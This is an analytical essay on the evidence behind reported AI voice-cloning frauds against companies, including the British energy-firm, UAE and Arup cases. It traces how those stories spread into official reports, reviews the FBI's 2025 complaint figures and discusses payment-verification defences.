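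Nisos was more sceptical about three other cases, which Symantec had described without naming the victims. In each, the BBC reported in July 2019, "seemingly deepfaked" audio of a chief executive had tricked a senior financial controller into transferring money. Symantec's technology chief, Hugh Thompson, said that the fakers had used background noise to cover their least convincing syllables. Within days, Axios' *The coming deepfakes threat to businesses* (2019) stated as fact that the thieves had trained an AI program on hours of the executives' speech and had stolen millions from each company. But by September, Symantec told the Post only that losses in one of the three cases ran into the millions, and it would not say whether the British theft was one of the three.

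If the British case was one of Symantec's three, those cases are partly the same evidence counted twice. Symantec published no audio and did not explain how it had recognised a deepfake, and according to Axios it was developing a product to detect them. Nisos pointed out that without recordings it was unclear whether these voices were synthetic, which is also true of the British call.

### What the insurer and the investigators may have known

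There is still a reasonable case for believing the AI account. Kirsch specialized in this kind of fraud, and he told the Journal that Euler Hermes had handled no other claim involving AI. The insurer evidently did not attribute every fake boss to software, and something about this case struck its staff as different. Nothing published suggests that the payout depended on whether the voice was synthetic, so Euler Hermes could have paid the claim as ordinary fake-president fraud. It gained publicity from the AI story but had no other known reason to prefer it. The director also knew his boss's voice, so a human mimic would have had to reproduce it well enough to fool him in more than one call.

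The Emirati finding could rest on a confession, a saved clip or a receipt for cloning software, any of which would be much stronger evidence than a victim's memory of a voice. Investigators can search phones and computers and question suspects, and the 2020 filing shows that they had identified at least some of the 17 people involved. The filing was a request for bank records, so it would not be surprising if it left such evidence out.

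On the other hand, Dubai's investigators were looking into money laundering. The suspects they could trace through bank accounts may only have moved the money, and people hired for that often know little about how the theft was done. The investigators may have had only the branch manager's word that the caller sounded like the director, and concluded that the voice was cloned because Euler Hermes had done so in a well-known case a year earlier. Euler Hermes told reporters what evidence it lacked, but the basis for the 2020 claim could be anything from a confession to a guess.

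## How did the two cases shape views of the risk, and what has happened since?

Most people who cited the two cases left out this uncertainty, but one of the first detailed studies of the subject kept it. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (Bateman, 2020), a working paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assessed ten ways criminals could use AI-made media to do financial harm. Its one real example of payment fraud was the British theft. Bateman wrote that the criminals had "apparently" used voice cloning and that, according to the insurer, commercial software was "likely" involved. He rated the financial threat at the time as low, and noted that skilled impersonators could already mimic voices without AI.

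Bateman had discussed a draft with more than thirty experts from finance, technology and regulation, who disagreed sharply about whether deepfakes were among the most serious technological problems facing the industry or were overhyped. He blamed the disagreement on a lack of data. Only a handful of cases were known, so one theft described by one insurer had a large influence on views of the risk.

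A month later, in an article on the Carnegie Endowment's website (2020), he dropped this caution and wrote that a chief executive's cloned voice "was used" to defraud the British company. He added that contacts in the financial industry had told him it was not an isolated case. These contacts may have given him better evidence, but more likely he was shortening the story for general readers.

### From news report to official document

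*Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) was the first big official study to use the British case. Trend Micro, a security company, published it with UNICRI, a United Nations crime institute, and Europol, the EU's police agency. It stated as fact that the caller had used deepfake audio, and it counted the theft among Symantec's three cases, although Symantec had declined to confirm to the Post that the theft was one of them. Philipp Amann, the Europol official who had commented on the theft in the Journal, was one of the study's writers.

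The same report found "surprisingly few" malicious deepfakes outside pornography. It suggested that most criminals lacked the skill to make a convincing fake, and that older tricks were cheaper and worked better. In one of its own examples, which supports this explanation, fraudsters needed only an editing program and genuine audio of Europol's former director, taken from a public interview, to demand €10,000 from someone. The victim evidently paid at least some money, because they later rang Europol to ask for it back.

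The FBI made a firmer prediction in a March 2021 notice, *Malicious Actors Almost Certainly Will Leverage Synthetic Content*. The bureau expected criminals and foreign agents to make growing use of synthetic media over the next 12 to 18 months, and it called the corporate version of the threat "Business Identity Compromise". The law firm WilmerHale explained the term to clients in *FBI Warns Companies of “Almost Certain” Threats from Deepfakes* as the use of deepfake tools to invent company personas or imitate real employees. The $35 million fraud can't have influenced the notice, because the fraud became public seven months later.

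The UAE case entered official material almost immediately after it became public. Within about a month, *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a set of slides by Sancho, Eira and Klayn, who had co-written the 2020 report, listed it as a "$35 million bank heist" next to the British case, without noting any doubt about either. Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), a study of deepfakes and policing, correctly referred to an employee of a company rather than a bank. But it also stated the use of deepfake audio as fact, citing only the original Forbes article.

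The newspaper Business Recorder then reported the $35 million fraud as an example from Europol, so a reader could reasonably have assumed that Europol had looked into the case. The claim came from Emirati investigators and reached the newspaper through the US Justice Department, Forbes and Europol, and nobody along the way is known to have added evidence.

The US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN (2024), issued an alert to help banks recognise deepfake fraud after receiving more reports of it from financial institutions since 2023. According to Reg Report's *Reports of suspected fraud using deepfake media spurs FinCEN to issue* (2024), the reports described suspected deepfakes, particularly fake identity documents used to get past identity checks. Fake documents have little in common with a phone call impersonating a boss, but the alert also covered business email compromise. Kennedy's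 *FinCEN Warns Financial Institutions of Rising Threat of Deepfake Fraud* (2024) reported that banks must now put a standard label on such reports, which should eventually make it possible to count them.

### Errors that stayed and errors that grew

Commercial and professional advice was looser. An undated warning from the insurer Munich Re, *DeepFake voice generation software presents a new frontier for fraudsters*, centres on the British theft, treats the AI voice as fact and ends by recommending insurance. To show that the danger was growing, it cites a 350 per cent rise in voice fraud between 2013 and 2017, a figure from Pindrop, which sells security software to call centres. Most of the fraudsters counted probably used their own voices, since cloning tools were barely available to the public even by 2017.

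Guidance for accountants was more confused. *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* (2025), published by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, still places the second fraud at a "United Arab Emirates bank", twenty months after Forbes corrected its article. It also says that the British director thought he was paying to close an acquisition. That detail comes from the 2020 case; for the British one, newspapers had reported an urgent payment to a supplier. This mix-up makes the two frauds look more alike than they were, as if one gang had repeated its method.

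An SC Magazine UK article from about the same time adds a more misleading claim, that the cloned voice was so convincing that it "bypassed the company's usual verification steps". No earlier account mentions any verification before the first payment. The only check the sources describe is the director's call to his real boss, which exposed the fraud.

The AI Incident Database's *Centennial Bank* page keeps the doubt about the case, describing a "reported" voice clone and a "purported" scheme, but it gets the deceived man's job title wrong. It calls him a "Hong Kong bank manager", and its summary calls him a bank manager for a Japanese company. The page lists Centennial Bank among those harmed, although the 2020 filing mentions the bank only because two of the transfers arrived there. It also lists "real-time speech synthesis technology" among the systems involved, a detail researchers might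 want to rely on, but nothing in the filing shows that the caller spoke through software in real time.

### The Arup fraud

A third case, now usually cited with these two, is much better documented. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. He was suspicious at first, but after the call he sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Prakash (2024) reported in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* that the employee discovered the fraud by checking with the head office in Britain, and that about a week passed between the first contact and the company's inquiry.

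Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent of police, said that everyone on the call except the victim was fake, according to the Hong Kong news site HKFP. The fraudsters had found video and audio of the real executives on YouTube and used deepfake technology to copy their voices. Chan said that they had recorded the videos in advance and had no dialogue with the victim.

Chan did not describe a forensic test or say whether the police had a recording of the call. The police may have relied on the employee's account and on the public footage that the fakes resembled. The evidence is still stronger than in either earlier case. The victim, Arup, has been named, and its spokesperson told Prakash that "fake voices and images were used". One good mimic could explain a phone call, but several familiar faces and voices would be much harder to fake without software. The fraudsters could in principle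 have dubbed real footage with human mimics, though nobody has suggested that they did.

Even in 2024, thieves who were after $25 million chose recordings over a live exchange, which makes a free-flowing conversation in a cloned voice in 2019 look even less likely. The comparison is imperfect because live video is harder to fake than live audio. The software improved quickly. Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security, chatted freely with a cloned voice of the actor Michael Gambon during a talk that ICAEW reported in January 2025, and said that this would have been impossible six months earlier.

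### What the FBI counted in 2025

Until recently there were almost no figures to compare with these stories, apart from Hong Kong's short list of deepfake frauds. The first substantial American count is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted that no earlier edition gave losses from AI-related scams, so there is no trend to examine yet.

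| 2025 complaints to the FBI | AI-related complaints | All complaints | AI-related losses | All losses | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | $893.3 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 72,984 | $632.0 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 24,768 | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |

About one in 180 complaints of business email compromise, the category closest to the two cases, involved AI. The FBI includes emails written with chatbots in this figure, so anywhere from none to all of the 135 AI-related complaints could have involved a cloned voice. The FBI separately counts "distress" scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams.

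The 135 complaints reported average losses of about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise as a whole. The British firm's loss of about $243,000 was close to that higher average. But a few large thefts could account for it. The $35 million stolen in January 2020 is more than the total lost to AI-related fraud of this kind in 2025, so one more theft of that size would have more than doubled the 2025 total.

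The count has errors in both directions. Complainants report what they believe happened, and the FBI warns that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The breakdown by type of crime also adds up to only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, so some cases of business email compromise may be missing from the 135. On the other hand, people who learn that the voice on the phone wasn't their boss's may now assume it was a clone, partly because they have heard of cases like these two, so the count may include some human impersonators. Someone who received a well-written fake email has less reason to suspect AI, so the FBI probably misses many AI-written emails.

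Even if the true number of cases involving AI were ten times the number counted, they would make up only about 5 per cent of complaints about business email compromise.

Surveys give far larger numbers but are much weaker evidence. In a Starling Bank survey cited by ICAEW, 28 per cent of British adults thought an AI voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the year to August 2024. Few of them can have had a way to check, and listeners in the experiments by Barrington and colleagues often failed to tell a clone from a real voice.

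### Early warning or thin anecdote?

The two cases can be seen as useful early warnings. They drew attention to a method that companies had not prepared for, several years before the Arup fraud showed what it could do. Someone who read about the British theft in 2019 and started checking payment requests by phone would have been better protected in 2024, whether or not "Johannes" was a clone. By 2025, Europol was warning in its assessment of organised crime that voice cloning and live video deepfakes were enabling new kinds of fraud and extortion (Fortune, 2025).

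A less favourable view is that two poorly documented cases made a rare method look established. The documents of 2020 to 2022 support this view fairly well. They repeat the same few examples of fake voices used against companies, with almost none beyond these two cases, Symantec's unnamed victims and the voicemail that Nisos analysed. Companies that worried about clones as a result may have paid less attention to ordinary fake emails and human callers, which still cause nearly all the reported losses from business email compromise, according to FBI figures.

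The figures support the second view on how common the method was and the first view on where things were heading. Bateman's forecast has held up best. He expected technically skilled criminals to use synthetic media in carefully tailored schemes while many others kept to simpler methods, and a 1 per cent share of losses five years later is consistent with that. The FBI's 2021 forecast is harder to judge because the bureau did not publish figures for AI-related complaints until long after the 12 to 18 months it covered.

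A warning can also turn out to be right even if the story that prompted it is wrong. The Arup fraud makes it more plausible that criminals would want to clone an executive's voice, but it is not evidence that anyone had done so in 2019 or 2020. Listing the three cases together, as ICAEW and SC Magazine UK do, makes the two earlier ones seem more credible.

The influence of the cases is also easy to overstate. They gave writers an opening example, but officials would probably have warned about deepfake fraud by 2024 even if neither had been reported, because FinCEN had its own reports from banks and Hong Kong's police had a case with a victim.

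### Checks that work on any voice

Companies can protect themselves without knowing whether a caller's voice was made with AI. The most useful check is for the employee to hang up and call the boss back on a number from the company's own records. A fraudster can fake the number he seems to be calling from, but he doesn't normally control where the employee's own call goes, so the check works however good the imitation is. Munich Re recommends this, and Buckley told ICAEW that ringing a chief executive back to confirm a request should become a "cultural norm".

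The British director and the Arup employee both discovered the fraud by contacting the real company, but only after they had sent money. This check has to come before the first payment, and it has to be routine, because an employee who checks only when a request seems suspicious is in effect accusing the boss of being an impostor.

Buckley also suggests confirming large payments through a second channel, such as email or a secure messaging service. But in both early cases the thieves were already using email to support the call, so a confirming email would have proved nothing if they had hacked the account or if the employee had replied to a false address. A second channel helps only if the employee starts the exchange, using contact details he already had. Even a call-back can fail if criminals have taken over the boss's phone line, but that is a separate and more difficult crime.

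The other strong defence is to require a second person to approve the payment. Early in the pandemic, the security firm NCC Group cited the British theft when it urged companies to keep such "four eyes" checks while their finance staff worked from home. If, for illustration, a fake call fools one employee in five, two employees who judge independently would both be fooled only once in 25 attempts. But if the second person signs because the first says the boss has called, the odds are still close to one in five. The second approver therefore has to contact the boss separately, or at least check the payee and the reason for the payment.

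No second approver appears in either published story. The victims were the head of a subsidiary and a branch manager, who may have had the authority to pay alone or to overrule anyone who objected. A rule that exempts senior managers would therefore have missed both frauds. Buckley would require extra confirmation only for payments above a set amount and for suppliers or countries new to the business. This keeps the burden manageable and would probably have covered both frauds.

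Advice on spotting the fake is less dependable. Buckley says that a clone's words may feel "off" compared with its intonation, and Prakash suggests asking someone on a video call to turn sideways or pick up a pencil. That request would have exposed Arup's recorded executives, but a junior employee might not have dared to make it of a chief financial officer. It would not expose a human mimic on the phone, and better software will remove the flaws that people are learning to look for. In 2022 Europol recommended that organisations that identify people by face or voice ask for live video instead of relying on audio alone, but two years later a video call persuaded the Arup employee to pay.
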